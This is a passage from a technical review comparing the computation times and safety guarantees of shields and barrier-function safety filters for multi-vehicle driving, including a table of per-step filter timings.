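At 50 km/h, with the paper's limits of 3 m/s² for acceleration and 6 m/s² for braking, $D$ is 21 metres. Two such cars must take each other into account if their centres are within 47 metres, which includes an allowance for their size. At 20 km/h, this distance between centres falls to 14 metres. Cars drive more slowly in dense traffic, so each has fewer relevant neighbours than the number of nearby cars might suggest. With 30 to 50 vehicles on the roundabout, the most constrained car had 9 to 12 relevant neighbours.

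Solving the QP took at most 0.2 ms. Nearly all the remaining time went into predicting the cars' motion, setting up the constraints and checking the result exactly, so a faster QP solver would hardly help. Slower-than-average steps also matter, because a late command can be dangerous. With 18 or more vehicles, the 95th percentile of step time stayed between 12 and 13.8 ms, which leaves most of the control period for communication.

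These figures are estimates for cars that compute in parallel. The researchers ran all the cars on one machine and added the time for shared preparation to the slowest car's time. They did not measure the delay of a real radio network.

### Why these times do not rank the methods

Shield synthesis is done once, while the filter runs at every step. At 8.0 ms per step and ten steps per second, a car uses 6.5 seconds of computing time in about 80 seconds of driving. This total matters less than the delay at each step, because a designer can wait 6.5 seconds for a shield before deployment, but a car cannot wait 200 ms for its next command.

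The tasks also differ. The platoon moves along a line, and each car chooses among three accelerations once per second. The filter of Gadipudi and colleagues handles continuous actions in a plane 20 times per second, and that of Xu and colleagues does so 10 times per second. The papers also report times from different processors, as medians, means or totals.

These computation times also correspond to different guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues' shield and the backup-horizon filter are both proven safe for their models, but the QP that takes 16.9 ms contains slack and has no such proof in discrete time.

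The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran several filters on the same machine with the same policies:

| Filter | Time per step |
|---|---|
| One-step barrier, exact geometry | 8.0 ms |
| Backup-horizon barrier, rounded vehicle shapes | 9.0 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 12.3 ms |
| Backup-horizon barrier, exact geometry | 12.6 ms |
| Backup-horizon barrier, centralised | 80.6 ms |

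Model predictive shielding and the decentralised backup-horizon filter with exact geometry use the same braking predictions, and their times differ by only 0.3 ms. Choosing between replacing an unsafe action and moving it to a nearby safe one therefore made almost no difference to computing time. Looking ahead until all the cars had stopped added 4.6 ms to the one-step filter, and solving one problem for the whole team added another 68 ms. The experiment did not include a shield computed by solving a game, so it does not show how long such a shield would take on the same task.
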